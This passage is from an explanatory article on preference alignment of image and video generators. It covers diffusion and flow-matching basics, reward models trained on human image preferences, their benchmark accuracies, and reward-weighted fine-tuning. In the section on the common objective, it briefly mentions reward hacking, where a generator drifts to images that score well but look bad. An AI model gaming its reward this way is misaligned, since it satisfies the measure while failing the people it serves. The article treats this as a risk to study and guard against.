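# Preference alignment of text-to-image and video generators

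## What preference alignment adds to an image or video generator

Text-to-image and text-to-video generators produce a picture or a clip from a written description, called the prompt. Developers build them in two stages. In the first, pretraining, the model learns to imitate a very large collection of captioned pictures or clips, most of them from the web. In the second, preference alignment, developers adjust the trained model so that its outputs better match what people prefer or require. The methods come largely from work on language models, where the same idea turned text predictors into assistants such as ChatGPT. The field is still much smaller for image generators. In *Alignment of Diffusion Models*, a 2024 survey updated in 2026, Liu, Shao and colleagues found that 93.5% of alignment papers were on language models and 6.5% on diffusion models, the family that includes most image generators.

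### From noise to a picture

A diffusion model learns to remove noise. In training, a computer takes a clean picture x₀ and mixes it with random Gaussian noise ε to get a noisy version x_t, where t stands for how much noise is in the mix. The network receives x_t, the noise level t and the prompt c, and predicts the noise. The denoising loss is its average squared error:

L_denoise = E ‖ε_θ(x_t, t, c) − ε‖²

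Here θ stands for the network's weights and E for the average over training pictures, noise levels and draws of noise. To generate a picture, the model starts from pure noise, then repeatedly subtracts part of the noise it predicts and adds a little fresh noise. Each repetition is a denoising step. According to *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2025), the original recipe typically needs 1,000 steps, with the early ones setting the global structure and the later ones adding fine detail. A single step from heavy noise to a clean picture would produce a blurry average of many possible pictures, because the prediction that minimizes the loss is an average over everything that could have produced x_t.

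Flow matching replaces the noise with a velocity. Draw a straight line from a picture x₀ to a noise sample x₁, so that x_t = (1 − t)x₀ + t·x₁. The velocity along that line is x₁ − x₀, and the network learns to predict it:

L_flow = E ‖v_θ(x_t, t, c) − (x₁ − x₀)‖²

Generation starts from noise at t = 1 and follows the predicted velocity backwards to t = 0. The usual sampler is deterministic (the same starting noise gives the same picture) and takes far fewer steps, 40 by default for the open model Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. *Flow-GRPO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes flow matching as the dominant choice in recent image and video generators. Lai and colleagues treat it as essentially equivalent to diffusion when the starting point is Gaussian noise, which is why most alignment methods carry over with modest changes. For video, x₀ is a whole clip instead of one picture, and the formulas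 are the same.

The prompt enters both networks as an extra input, and developers usually strengthen its effect with classifier-free guidance. During training they blank out the prompt in about one example in ten, so that the same network learns to predict with a prompt and without one (∅). At sampling time they exaggerate the difference between the two predictions:

ε_guided = ε_θ(x_t, t, ∅) + ω · (ε_θ(x_t, t, c) − ε_θ(x_t, t, ∅))

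With ω = 0 the model ignores the prompt, and with ω = 1 it uses the ordinary prompted prediction. Above 1, the pictures typically follow the prompt more closely and vary less. The same formula works for velocities. Guidance only amplifies what the network already associates with the prompt. If the training pictures captioned "portrait" are mostly mediocre, a higher ω strengthens the features the network associates with that word but adds no information about which portraits people like. Lai and colleagues call such results "on-condition but off-preference".

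### What imitation leaves out

Both losses compare one array of numbers with another. Neither has a term for whether the picture is attractive, shows three cats when the prompt asks for three, or would hurt somebody. The network gets some indirect training in following prompts, since the caption is an input and an accurate caption helps predict the noise. But a missing cat increases the loss only by what it adds to the average squared error, and a large, detailed background may well affect that average more than the number of cats.

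The average picture on the web is also not what most users want, and developers have reasons to keep ordinary and even bad pictures in the training set. In *Krea 2 Technical Report*, a June 2026 account of an image generator, Lee, Millon and colleagues argue that an undesirable picture can be useful if its caption is accurate, because developers can later steer the model away from a fault it has learned to recognize. They use quality scores in pretraining only to drop extremely poor pictures. The loss rewards a model for imitating such a collection, and a model that imitates it perfectly will reproduce its faults about as often as they occur.

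The same report notes that training captions are rich in visual detail, while users type short, ambiguous prompts or only suggest a mood. A short prompt leaves most of the picture unspecified, and a model that only imitates its training data will add whatever usually appeared with those words. Lee and colleagues consider a strong base model useful only if users can reliably access the capabilities they care about.

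Better data can partly close the gap without preference alignment. Krea, the company behind the model, also fine-tunes on a small set of hand-picked pictures, and found that past a certain volume the quality of that set matters far more than its size. But imitating good examples gives the model no direct signal about its own bad outputs. Preference optimization and reinforcement learning supply that signal, and they come last in Krea's pipeline. Krea (2026) released both a raw checkpoint from before this later training and a finished one, Turbo. *Lens* (2026), another image-model report, explains the later stages more generally as going beyond likelihood-based pretraining by optimizing directly for human preferences, a reward model's judgments or the criteria of a task.

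### Turning choices into a score

The raw material is the preference pair: two outputs for the same prompt, of which a person has marked one as the winner and the other as the loser. A comparison spares the raters from having to agree on what seven out of ten means. To turn many such choices into a score, researchers mostly use the Bradley-Terry model, which assumes that each output x has a score r(x, c) for the prompt c and that

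P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B), with σ(u) = 1 / (1 + e^(−u))

Suppose picture A scores 1.2 and picture B scores 0.2. The difference is 1, and σ(1) is about 0.73, so the model predicts that people will choose A 73% of the time. Scores of 11.2 and 10.2 would give the same prediction, because only the difference counts. A difference of 2 gives 88%, and equal scores give 50%.

A reward model is a network that learns to output these scores. Its training loss for one pair is −log σ(r_winner − r_loser). In the example, the loss is 0.31 if the rater chose A and 1.31 if the rater chose B, so the unexpected choice changes the scores more. Lai and colleagues show that minimizing this loss over a dataset amounts to matching the predicted win probabilities to how often people chose each picture.

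Because this assumption gives each picture a single score, it hides disagreement among raters. If half of them love A and hate B while the other half feel the reverse, the two pictures get equal scores, just as they would if no rater had a preference.

### The common objective

Given a score, most alignment methods pursue some version of the same goal:

maximize E[r(x, c)] − β · KL(p_θ(x|c) ‖ p_ref(x|c))

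The first term is the average reward of the generator's outputs. The second, the KL penalty, measures how far the generator's output distribution, p_θ, has moved from the reference model's, p_ref. The reference model is a frozen copy of the generator from before alignment. The penalty is needed because r only predicts human judgment, and a generator that drifts far enough can produce pictures that score well but look bad (reward hacking).

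This problem has an exact solution, and it takes only a line or two to find. The KL term is the average of log(p_θ/p_ref) over the generator's outputs. Substituting that and collecting terms turns the whole objective into −β · KL(p_θ ‖ p*) plus a constant, where

p*(x|c) ∝ p_ref(x|c) · exp(r(x, c)/β)

A KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only when the two distributions are identical. So the best possible generator is p*, which is the reference model with each picture's probability multiplied by a factor that grows with its reward.

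How much it grows depends on β. For some prompt, the reference model might produce only two pictures, a plain one 90% of the time and a striking one 10% of the time, with scores of 0.2 and 1.2. Alignment raises the striking picture's share to 11% at β = 10, 23% at β = 1, and 86% at β = 0.25. Lowering β therefore increases the reward by concentrating the generator on the highest-scoring pictures, but it also moves the generator further from the reference model, reduces diversity, and makes any error in the score more harmful.

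The multiplication also limits what alignment can do, at least in the exact solution. A picture that the reference model never produces keeps a probability of zero, however high its reward, and no finite penalty removes a picture altogether. With β = 1, a penalty of 5 points makes a harmful picture about 148 times rarer relative to pictures without the penalty, but a service that generates millions of pictures a day would probably still produce some.

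### Why the probability of a picture is hard to compute

For a language model, p_θ(x|c) is easy to compute, because the probability of a sentence is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before, and one pass through the network produces them all. Some image generators work the same way. *Balancing Performance and Diversity in GRPO Autoregressive Text-to-Image Post-Training* (2026) studies reinforcement learning for models that build a picture out of discrete visual tokens, and the language-model formulas apply more or less directly to these models.

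A diffusion model reaches its picture through a chain of noisy intermediates, x_T, …, x₁, and many different chains can end in the same picture. Its probability is the integral over all of them:

p_θ(x₀|c) = ∫ p(x_T) · ∏ p_θ(x_{t−1}|x_t, c) dx₁…dx_T

The product runs over all T denoising steps, and every intermediate has as many dimensions as the picture, so nobody can evaluate this exactly. With the deterministic sampler of flow matching, only one path leads to a given picture, but one still has to track how the velocity field stretches and squeezes space along that path. Lai and colleagues call this computationally intensive and add that gradients taken through a whole sampling path can vanish or explode.

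The probability of a single step, by contrast, is simple to compute. In a standard diffusion model, p_θ(x_{t−1}|x_t, c) is a Gaussian whose mean the network predicts, so its logarithm is a scaled squared distance plus a constant. The KL penalty for one step is proportional to the squared difference between the generator's prediction and the reference model's. The sum of these penalties over all steps is an upper bound on how far the distribution of finished images drifts from the reference model's, which is good enough for training.

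Each family of methods avoids the integral differently. Reward-weighted fine-tuning replaces the log-probability with the denoising loss (a suitably weighted version of that loss bounds it) and weights each sample in proportion to its reward. Direct preference optimization (DPO) needs only the ratio between the generator's probability and the reference model's, for both the winner and the loser. Its diffusion version bounds that ratio using one randomly chosen step, so training compares denoising errors. Reinforcement learning treats every denoising step as a decision with a known Gaussian probability, scores the finished picture, and makes the steps that led to good scores more likely. For flow matching, this requires randomness in the sampler, which the Flow-GRPO method of Liu and colleagues adds without changing the distribution at each time. Reward-gradient methods need no probabilities,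 because they differentiate the score with respect to the picture and carry the derivative back through the denoising steps into the weights, which takes considerable memory. Test-time methods don't change the weights, and instead steer or select samples during generation.

### Appeal, faithfulness and safety

"Preference" covers at least three requirements: that the picture look good, match the prompt, and be harmless. Common scores blend them. For example, PickScore, a reward model trained on people's choices between pictures for the same prompt, gives one number for visual quality and prompt-following together.

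Appeal, faithfulness and safety call for different pictures when the prompt is "blurry phone photo of Senator X in handcuffs outside a bar", with a real senator's name in place of X. The most appealing picture is probably sharp, well lit and well composed. A faithful one has the blur and bad flash of a real phone photo, and a face that anyone would recognize. A safe one does not show that face in an arrest that never happened, and perhaps the generator should produce no picture at all. Each gain in faithfulness makes the picture less safe, because it becomes more convincing as false evidence.

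Appeal and faithfulness also conflict in cases other than the senator example. Lee and colleagues object to automatic quality filters because a filter may classify a blurry picture as poor when the blur was a deliberate artistic choice. People also disagree about what is appealing. The announcement of a 2025 model, Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.1 Krea [dev]*, advertises it as "opinionated" and free of the oversaturated "AI look", so at least some developers regard the usual polished style as a defect.

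A single score lets a strong result on one requirement offset a weak result on another. If the sharp picture of the senator gets 2 points for appeal and loses 1 for ignoring the word "blurry", it beats a faithful picture that gets nothing for appeal and half a point for accuracy. The Bradley-Terry model creates a further difficulty for safety because its scores have no zero point. When both pictures in a pair show the senator in handcuffs, the rater still has to choose a winner, and training raises that picture's score relative to the other, even though neither is acceptable. Preference pairs teach a generator to avoid the scene only if some include a harmless alternative and the raters choose it.

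## Reward models that predict which image people prefer

Researchers test a reward model on preference pairs held out from its training. Its accuracy is the share of pairs in which the model scores the image people chose higher, so random guessing gives 50%.

### A score without a prompt

The LAION aesthetic predictor of 2022, from the organization behind a collection of five billion captioned web images, is about the simplest useful example. It builds on CLIP, a network that OpenAI trained to turn pictures and texts into vectors so that a picture and its caption end up close together. The predictor passes CLIP's vector for a picture through a small network that outputs an aesthetic score. It doesn't use CLIP's text side, so an attractive photograph of a dog gets the same score whether the user asked for a dog or a bridge.

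This doesn't matter when a developer only wants to sort pictures that have no prompt yet, such as candidates for a training set. But the score has biases. Ma, Shui and colleagues (2025) needed good photographs from the web for *HPSv3*, but found that the public predictor strongly favored oil paintings, so they retrained it on 20,000 annotated pictures before using it.

### ImageReward and the limits of agreement

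In *ImageReward*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023) built what they call the first general-purpose reward model for text-to-image generation, and most later reward models follow the same steps. The researchers started with prompts that users had typed into Stable Diffusion. An algorithm selected 10,000 that varied in meaning, each with four to nine images, which gave 177,304 possible image pairs.

A professional annotation company supplied the raters. For each prompt, they first noted its category and any problems, then rated every image for alignment with the prompt, fidelity and harmlessness, and finally ranked the images from best to worst. They had a written guide for trading off these qualities when they conflicted. Inspectors checked every annotation and sent invalid ones back. After two months, 8,878 prompts and 136,892 image pairs remained. The reward model is trained only on the rankings,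 so it learns the raters' judgments about harm only as part of their overall preferences.

The backbone is BLIP, a pretrained network for images and text whose text part can attend directly to regions of the picture. A small added network turns BLIP's output into a score. Xu and colleagues trained the model with the Bradley-Terry loss from the previous section and froze 70% of the backbone's layers because the model overfitted quickly. On 6,399 pairs from 466 held-out prompts, it reached 65.1% accuracy, compared with 57.4% for the LAION predictor and 54.8% for the similarity between CLIP's vectors for the prompt and the picture, a common score at the time.

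An accuracy of 65% is enough to make a reward model useful when there are many images to choose from. Xu and colleagues used several scoring models to select the best images from batches of up to 64, then had people rank the selections. ImageReward's selections ranked above CLIP's 69.3% of the time and above randomly chosen images 77.1% of the time. They also trained a generator using the gradient of ImageReward's score, a method they called ReFL.

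On 778 further pairs, two annotators agreed with each other 65.3% of the time, and the model agreed with an annotator equally often. A better model could probably exceed that rate. If a majority share p of people prefer picture A, two random people agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², while a perfect model, which always picks the majority's favorite, agrees with a random person with probability p. If opinion were split in the same proportion on every pair, 65.3% agreement would imply p ≈ 0.78, and a perfect model would score 78%. If some pairs were unanimous and the rest were coin flips, it would score only 65.3%. Real pairs presumably lie between these extremes. Xu and colleagues also chose test prompts from annotators who agreed more with the researchers, which should raise the maximum possible score a little.

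### PickScore and HPSv2

Two other reward models from 2023 used the same approach but collected preferences from different groups of people. PickScore was trained on Pick-a-Pic, a collection of about 584,000 comparisons made by users of image generators. HPSv2 was trained on HPDv2, which contains about 798,000 comparisons made by recruited annotators, on prompts that ChatGPT had cleaned up. Both are fine-tuned versions of CLIP. Ma and colleagues show that their losses, though written differently, reduce to the Bradley-Terry loss.

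Xu and colleagues object to collecting users' clicks, which they consider noisy and not based on any consistent standard. The complaint is fair, but users know what they meant by their own prompts, which hired annotators have to guess.

Ma and colleagues tested these scorers and their own later model, HPSv3, on the test sets of all the main collections. The table shows accuracy in percent.

| Test set | CLIP similarity (ViT-H/14 version) | LAION predictor | ImageReward | PickScore | HPSv2 | HPSv3 |
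|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageReward's | 57.1 | 57.4 | 65.1 | 61.6 | 65.7 | 66.8 |
| Pick-a-Pic's | 60.8 | 56.8 | 61.1 | 70.5 | 63.8 | 72.8 |
| HPDv2's | 65.1 | 76.8 | 74.0 | 79.8 | 83.3 | 85.4 |
| HPDv3's | 48.6 | 59.9 | 58.6 | 65.6 | 65.3 | 76.9 |

A scorer's accuracy depends heavily on whose choices it has to predict. PickScore beats HPSv2 by almost seven points on the choices of Pick-a-Pic's users but loses to it by three and a half on HPDv2. The LAION predictor, which never receives the prompt, beats ImageReward on HPDv2. A scorer can evidently predict most of the choices in that dataset from the images' appearance alone, so high accuracy there is weak evidence that it measures how well an image matches the prompt.

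### HPSv3

By 2025 the older collections had fallen behind the generators. HPDv2 stopped at Stable Diffusion 2.0, and its few real photographs were of low quality, so nothing in it showed a scorer what a really good picture looks like. Ma and colleagues therefore assembled HPDv3, with 1.17 million comparisons over 1.08 million pictures. They ran newer generators, among them FLUX.1 and Stable Diffusion 3, on HPDv2's prompts. They collected choices that Midjourney's users had made on Discord. And they selected 57,759 good photographs from the web, had a vision-language model caption each one, and gave the captions to generators as prompts, so that photographs and generated pictures could compete. (The photograph has an edge in such a contest, because the caption describes it and not its rival.)

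To qualify, an annotator had to agree with a panel of 20 professional artists on at least 16 of 20 sample pairs. Annotators were told to weigh detail, artistry, aesthetics and fit with the text together, not to judge by the text alone, and to ignore image size. Between 9 and 19 annotators judged each pair. In two published examples, the average time per judgment was about six and ten seconds.

The final training mix has 1.5 million pairs, since it also includes parts of the Pick-a-Pic and ImageReward data. The backbone is Qwen2-VL-7B, a vision-language model with seven billion parameters, all of which Ma and colleagues fine-tuned. It outputs two numbers for each picture, a mean μ and a standard deviation s, and treats the score as a draw from that Gaussian. The predicted probability that A beats B is then an average over both draws:

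P(A preferred to B) = ∬ σ(r_A − r_B) · N(r_A; μ_A, s_A) · N(r_B; μ_B, s_B) dr_A dr_B

If the means differ by 2 and both scores have zero standard deviation, the picture with the higher mean has an 88% predicted chance of being preferred, as before. With a standard deviation of 2 on each score, the chance falls to about 73%. The model can therefore predict a probability closer to 50% for a hard pair without moving the means together, and a wrong label on such a pair changes the means less. The picture with the higher mean still gets the higher probability, so the Gaussian can improve accuracy only through its effect on training. Accuracy rose from 76.3% to 76.9% on HPDv3's test set and from 70.6% to 72.8% on Pick-a-Pic's.

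Changing the backbone and the data together matters far more. HPSv2, with the old backbone and the old data, scores 65.3% on HPDv3's test set. Ma and colleagues got 66.6% when they trained the new backbone on HPDv2 alone, and 63.5% when they trained CLIP, the old backbone, under HPSv3's conditions. The new backbone and new data together reach 76.9%. Some of that gain must come from training and testing on pairs from the same pipeline, but CLIP had the same advantage and still scored lower than HPSv2.

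Ma and colleagues report that HPSv3 reaches 72.8% accuracy on Pick-a-Pic's test set. Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *DiT-Reward*, later ran the released model under the official protocol and got 65.1%. That would put HPSv3 behind the older PickScore on this test set, though PickScore was trained on Pick-a-Pic data.

### How much the filter explains

For this part of the data, Ma and colleagues kept only pairs on which the annotators largely agreed. They give the cut-off as 90% in one place and 95% in another. It applies to a confidence score, not the share of votes; for example, one pair that split eight to one scored 0.98. The dataset's description implies that contested pairs were also removed from the test set.

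The filter certainly raises the maximum accuracy a model can reach. A perfect model can score well above 90% on near-unanimous pairs, but might only reach the seventies on ImageReward's unfiltered ones. On ImageReward's test set, HPSv3 gets only 66.8%, less than two points more than the 2023 model, despite about eleven times as much training data. The twelve-point difference between 76.9% and 65.1% doesn't measure how much reward models improved, because the two scores come from different test sets.

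But the filter makes the test easier for every model, and the older scorers still did not do better on HPDv3. None of them exceeds 65.6% accuracy there, and CLIP similarity scores slightly below chance. So the filter does not explain HPSv3's lead over them. If nearly everyone agrees on the test pairs, disagreement between people also cannot explain why HPSv3 gets 23% of them wrong. Its accuracy on the discarded pairs would show how it behaves where people differ, but the paper's accuracy tables do not include it.

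### Five million votes

The largest preference dataset so far takes the opposite approach, keeping conflicting votes when people disagree about a type of picture. It comes from Arena, a website where visitors type a prompt, see pictures from two unnamed models and vote for one. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (Ban, Hsu and colleagues, October 2026) describes a reward model trained on more than five million of these votes, cast between April 2025 and June 2026 on pictures from over 100 generators. The researchers removed careless voters and poor prompts but did not select for agreement, and each training example is one person's vote.

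The backbone is Qwen3.6-27B, almost four times the size of HPSv3's, and a single linear layer computes the score from its last hidden state. During training, Ban and colleagues slightly changed each picture's brightness, contrast, saturation and hue and added faint noise, to make the score less sensitive to these details.

Besides measuring accuracy on held-out pairs, they used the reward model to train the open generator FLUX.2 [dev]. They repeated the training with versions of the reward model saved after about 10,000, 100,000 and 500,000 votes, and after the full 5.6 million. The resulting generators had win rates against the original of 0.537, 0.607, 0.611 and 0.642. More votes gave better generators, but most of the gain came early. Going from 10,000 votes to 100,000 added seven percentage points, and going from 100,000 to 5.6 million added another three and a half.

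The experiment has several limitations. An AI model, Gemini-3.5-flash, judged the 1,000 comparisons, and a sample of that size has a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points, so the difference between 0.607 and 0.611 is well within chance variation. Ban and colleagues ran each training once and reported the best of five checkpoints. The reward also included rubric rewards for following the prompt, and with the preference score alone the full reward model achieved only 0.507. When they replaced the Arena model with the much older PickScore, Gemini gave the generator a clearly lower score of 0.581. A second judge, GPT-5.4, favored the PickScore version instead, scoring it 0.611 against 0.561 for the Arena version. These results make it hard to tell how much the extra five million votes helped.

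### Judges that write, and rubrics that learn

HPSv3 and the Arena model are both vision-language models modified to output a score instead of text. An unmodified vision-language model can also be shown the prompt and two images and asked which is better and why. *AutoRubric-T2I* (Kao, Huo and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches on Multimodal RewardBench 2, a benchmark that none of the scorers had trained on. Gemini-3-Flash, judging pairs directly, chose correctly 70.8% of the time, and HPSv3 59.4%. On HPSv3's own test set, HPSv3 did better, with 74.0% against Gemini's 65.6%. Fine-tuning on preferences apparently teaches a model how one group of raters judges images from one mix of prompts, and much of that does not carry over to other raters and prompts.

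Judging in pairs takes many more model passes when training a generator, however. Ban and colleagues sampled 24 pictures for each prompt, which a scalar model can score in 24 passes, while comparing every pair takes 276. Grading pictures one at a time avoids this, but the judge then often gives both pictures in a pair the same grade. Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model, reached 59.4% accuracy when it compared pairs and only 26.5% when it graded each picture separately. Counting each tie as half correct raises the second figure to 58.0%, so the model judged roughly as well but its grading scale was too coarse.

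AutoRubric-T2I, the method that Kao and colleagues propose, obtains a finer scale from explicit questions. A vision-language model looks at 256 preference pairs, explains why people chose as they did, and turns the explanations into general criteria. For each criterion a judge then looks at one picture at a time and gives its probability of answering "yes". The score is a weighted sum:

r(x, c) = Σ_j w_j · P(yes | criterion j, x, c)

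Logistic regression on the 256 pairs sets the weights, with a penalty that pushes the weights of useless or redundant criteria to zero. Kao and colleagues keep only positive weights, because otherwise a picture could lose points for meeting a criterion. The vision-language model then proposes new criteria based on the pairs that the current criteria still get wrong, and the cycle repeats.

With these rubrics, Qwen3-VL-8B rose to 62.5% on the benchmark, ahead of HPSv3. Gemini-3-Flash reached 71.4%, barely more than its 70.8% without them, but the rubrics also let it score each picture separately. The small number of pairs somewhat understates how much data the method depends on. It chooses its 256 examples with an existing reward model, itself trained on a large dataset, and relies heavily on Gemini's own training. Still, a developer can read and correct the resulting list of criteria, which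 nobody can do with the weights of HPSv3.

### Criteria that change with the request

AutoRubric-T2I applies the same criteria to every prompt. Qian, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *DyCoRM*, argue that people's criteria vary with the prompt, so that readable text may decide between two posters, and facial expression between two story illustrations. For their dataset, one annotator proposed five criteria for each prompt and its two pictures, and others edited the list until three in a row made no changes. Annotators then compared the pictures on each criterion and overall. The dataset contains 94,572 criteria for 23,378 pairs.

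Their model, DyCoRM, first learns to write such criteria and then to predict the winner under a given one. On single criteria it was right 69.7% of the time, compared with 51.1% for HPSv3, which reached 73.2% on overall preference for the same benchmark. The comparison is a bit unfair to HPSv3, which received the criterion as extra text in the prompt and had never seen such input in training. GPT-5, which can follow instructions, got 58.8%. So part of the gap reflects the unfamiliar format, and part of it DyCoRM's training on data of the same kind. The result does at least show that adding a criterion such as lighting to the prompt is not enough to make an overall scorer judge by it. Like the judges that compare pairs, DyCoRM outputs a comparison instead of a score, because that version worked better, and it also needs many comparisons when there are many pictures.

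### Scores from the generator's own features

An image generator has to represent a good deal about images to make them, and Yang and colleagues tested whether a reward model can use those representations. Their model, DiT-Reward, passes a finished image through the network of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, adding a little noise first because that network has only worked on noisy input. It collects the network's internal activations at four depths, and a separate small network turns their averages into a score.

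They used HPSv3's training mix and reached 77.6% on HPDv3's test set, against HPSv3's 76.9%. When they froze the generator and trained only the small network on top, the model still scored 72.3%, compared with 63.5% for CLIP trained under HPSv3's conditions. A generator that learned only to remove noise from captioned pictures therefore already contains much of the information needed to predict people's choices. The result did not hold on ImageReward's test set, where the frozen version scored 57.5%, about the same as the LAION predictor.

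Stable Diffusion works on a compressed version of the picture, which DiT-Reward can score without first decoding it into pixels. This takes 54 milliseconds per picture, compared with 89 for HPSv3. Yang and colleagues then trained the same generator with each reward model. Two AI judges gave the generator trained with DiT-Reward higher marks for realism, detail and visual quality, but slightly lower marks for following the prompt.

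### What preference training erodes

To tell whether a picture matches "a red cup to the left of two plates", a reward model has to recognize colors, positions and numbers. Ordinary preference pairs test this poorly because the two pictures also differ in style and polish. *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* (Su, Wang and colleagues, November 2026) instead used a single picture with two descriptions, one right and one wrong, and checked which description got the higher score.

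PickScore was right 50.6% of the time on one test of spatial relations and 52.8% on one of counting. ImageReward and HPSv2 were also close to chance on several tests. HPSv3 did better, averaging 76.5% over the whole suite. But Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the vision-language model that Su and colleagues identify as its starting point, averaged 89.4% when they asked it whether the picture was a good image of the description. They attribute the 12.9-point drop to training on human preferences. Ma and colleagues say they built HPSv3 from the older Qwen2-VL, so some of the gap may be a difference between the two versions. In Su and colleagues' own experiments, where the starting model is known, a smaller model also lost visual understanding when they fine-tuned it on ImageReward's data.

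Their explanation is that preference pairs allow a shortcut. One can split any score into a part a(x) that depends only on the picture, its average over all prompts, and a remainder m(x, c) that measures the match. For an ordinary pair the loss depends on

[a(x_winner) − a(x_loser)] + [m(x_winner, c) − m(x_loser, c)]

If the preferred image is usually also the more attractive one, the reward model can lower its loss by scoring attractiveness, a(x), and neglecting how well the image matches its description. When the comparison is between two descriptions of the same image, a(x) cancels and only the match affects the loss.

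More cautious fine-tuning did not solve the problem. Updating fewer weights preserved slightly more visual understanding but lowered preference accuracy, and averaging the weights with those of the original model did not help. Su and colleagues solved it by changing the data. They converted existing datasets on counting, color and position into about 37,000 pairs with a shared picture, and mixed them with ImageReward's 120,000 ordinary pairs. A model with only two billion parameters then reached 66.3% on ImageReward's test set, about as good as HPSv3, and understood pictures much better than the other preference-trained scorers. When it picked the best of 50 pictures from the fast generator FLUX.1-schnell, 78.1% of its picks satisfied prompts about objects, colors, counts and positions, compared with 75.7% for the next-best scorer.

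### What one number cannot represent

A single score puts all images for a prompt in one order, but people's preferences may not fit any such order. They may prefer A to B for its colors, B to C for its composition, and C to A because only C has the right number of cats. No three scores can reproduce all these preferences. Qian and colleagues deliberately included pairs in their benchmark where the better image depends on the criterion. A scalar model ranks each such pair the same way every time, and its scores don't show which criterion determined the ranking.

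Disagreement between people is harder to fix than disagreement between criteria, because better criteria do not remove it. Suppose 60% of users want a flat illustration for some prompt and 40% want a photograph. The Bradley-Terry model represents this split accurately as a score difference of ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, but a generator that maximizes the score amplifies the majority preference. If the reference model produces both styles equally often, the exact solution from the previous section, with β = 0.1, multiplies the illustration's relative share by e^(0.41/0.1), or about 58. The aligned generator then draws an illustration 98% of the time, so the 40% of users who wanted a photograph almost never get one, even though the reward model made no error.

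HPSv3's Gaussian cannot distinguish a divided public from an indifferent one, because a large standard deviation only moves the prediction towards 50%. Dropping contested pairs from the training data probably makes the problem worse. A model trained mostly on near-unanimous choices has few examples of even splits, and may give very different scores to two images that people are evenly divided over.

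## Fine-tuning on images weighted by their reward

The simplest way to use a reward model, called filtered fine-tuning, is to generate many images, keep those with the highest scores, and fine-tune the generator on them with its usual denoising or flow-matching loss. Developers can reuse their pretraining code. Training doesn't need the reward's derivative, so any numerical score works, including one given by a person.

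Filtering images by reward discards most of the information in the scores. If a developer keeps the best 4 of 16 images, the fourth-best counts as much as the best, while the fifth-best is dropped even if it scored almost as high as the fourth. Reward-weighted fine-tuning keeps all 16 and gives each a weight that grows with its reward. Filtering is the special case where every weight is 0 or 1.

### What the weighted loss learns

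Let q(x₀|c) be the distribution of the training images for prompt c, which are usually the generator's own outputs. With a weight w(x₀) that is never negative, the flow-matching loss becomes

L_w = E[ w(x₀) · ‖v_θ(x_t, t, c) − (x₁ − x₀)‖² ]

For a diffusion model, the weight multiplies the error in the predicted noise instead. Now write ℓ(x₀) for one image's average error over all noise levels and draws of noise, and write the average over images as an integral:

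L_w = ∫ w(x₀) q(x₀|c) ℓ(x₀) dx₀ = Z · ∫ [w(x₀) q(x₀|c) / Z] ℓ(x₀) dx₀, with Z = ∫ w(x₀) q(x₀|c) dx₀

Dividing by Z makes the bracket a probability distribution. The weighted loss is therefore Z times the ordinary loss on images from w·q/Z. The constant factor doesn't change where the minimum is, so a generator that learns perfectly will produce images from w·q/Z. Fan, Shen and colleagues (2025) prove this for flow matching in *Online Reward-Weighted Fine-Tuning of Flow Matching with Wasserstein Regularization*, provided Z is positive and finite.

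An exponential weight, w = exp(r/β), suits Bradley-Terry scores because they have no fixed zero point. Adding a constant to every score multiplies all the weights by the same factor, which Z cancels. If the weight were the reward itself, scores of 1.2 and 0.2 would give one image six times the weight of the other, while the equivalent scores of 11.2 and 10.2 would give it only about 10% more.

If q is the reference model, exponential weights also turn w·q/Z into p*, the exact solution of the common objective from the first section. *A Survey of Flow Matching in Reinforcement Learning* (Nahim, Khan and Ju, 2026) describes this solution as the basis of many methods for training generative models by reinforcement learning. In principle, one round of weighted fine-tuning can therefore reach p* without computing the probability of any image. But a small β concentrates the loss on very few images.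 If one of 24 images has a weight of 100 and the others each have a weight of 1, that image has 81% of the total weight, and the generator mostly learns to copy it.

### An early test on counts, colors and backgrounds

The best-known early example is *Aligning Text-to-Image Models using Human Feedback* by Lee, Liu and colleagues (2023), from Google Research and Berkeley (not the Lee of the Krea report). They generated 27,528 images with Stable Diffusion 1.5 from simple prompts such as "two green dogs on the table". Raters marked each image good or bad based only on whether it matched the prompt. The researchers balanced the dataset between the two labels, but 70% of the images for color prompts were good, compared with only 34% of those for counting prompts.

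The reward model, a small network on top of CLIP's vectors, learned to predict the labels. Its output, roughly between 0 and 1, became each image's weight. Lee and colleagues added 16,000 unlabeled images from the generator, which the reward model could score without more human labeling. They also added the ordinary, unweighted loss on 625,000 pretraining images to keep the generator from forgetting how natural images look.

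Human raters then compared the fine-tuned model with the original on 120 prompts, nine raters to each comparison. In half of the comparisons, at least seven of the nine said the fine-tuned model's images matched the prompt better. The model also drew the right number of tigers, although tigers did not appear in the rated data. It did slightly worse on image quality, winning by the same margin in 10% of comparisons, while the original won in 15%. Lee and colleagues noticed oversaturated colors, duplicated objects and less variety. They suspected that raters had approved many saturated images in the rated data because their instructions concerned only the match with the prompt.

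The added data reduced the loss of image quality from fine-tuning. FID, a distance between the statistics of generated and real pictures (lower is better), was 14.0 for the original model and rose to 26.6 after fine-tuning on the rated images alone. Adding the unlabeled images limited the rise to 21.0, and adding the pretraining pictures as well limited it to 16.8. The average reward on the test prompts was 0.79 in both of the last two cases, so the pretraining pictures improved quality without lowering the reward.

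Lee and colleagues also compared fine-tuning with selecting the best images from the original model. They generated 16 images per prompt and kept the four with the highest predicted reward. Raters preferred these to four random images by the seven-vote margin 46% of the time, with no loss of quality. Against this selection, the fine-tuned model won on matching the prompt by 20% to 10% but lost on quality by 20% to 3%. Each time the model is used, selection requires generating four images for every one delivered, whereas fine-tuning takes a fixed amount of computation once.

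### Sampling again from the updated model

Lee and colleagues took all their generated training images from the original generator and never used new ones from the improved version, which limits how much the training can achieve. Suppose a third of the original pictures for "four dogs" are correct, and the reward model scores correct pictures 0.9 and incorrect ones 0.2. Perfectly fitting the reward-weighted distribution w·q/Z raises the share of correct pictures to 69%, and more training on the same pictures won't raise it further. A second round on new pictures from the updated generator, weighted the same way, would raise it to 91%.

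Fan and colleagues analyzed what happens when the rounds continue. Each one multiplies the current distribution by w again, so after N rounds the generator produces images from

w(x₀)^N · q(x₀|c) / Z_N

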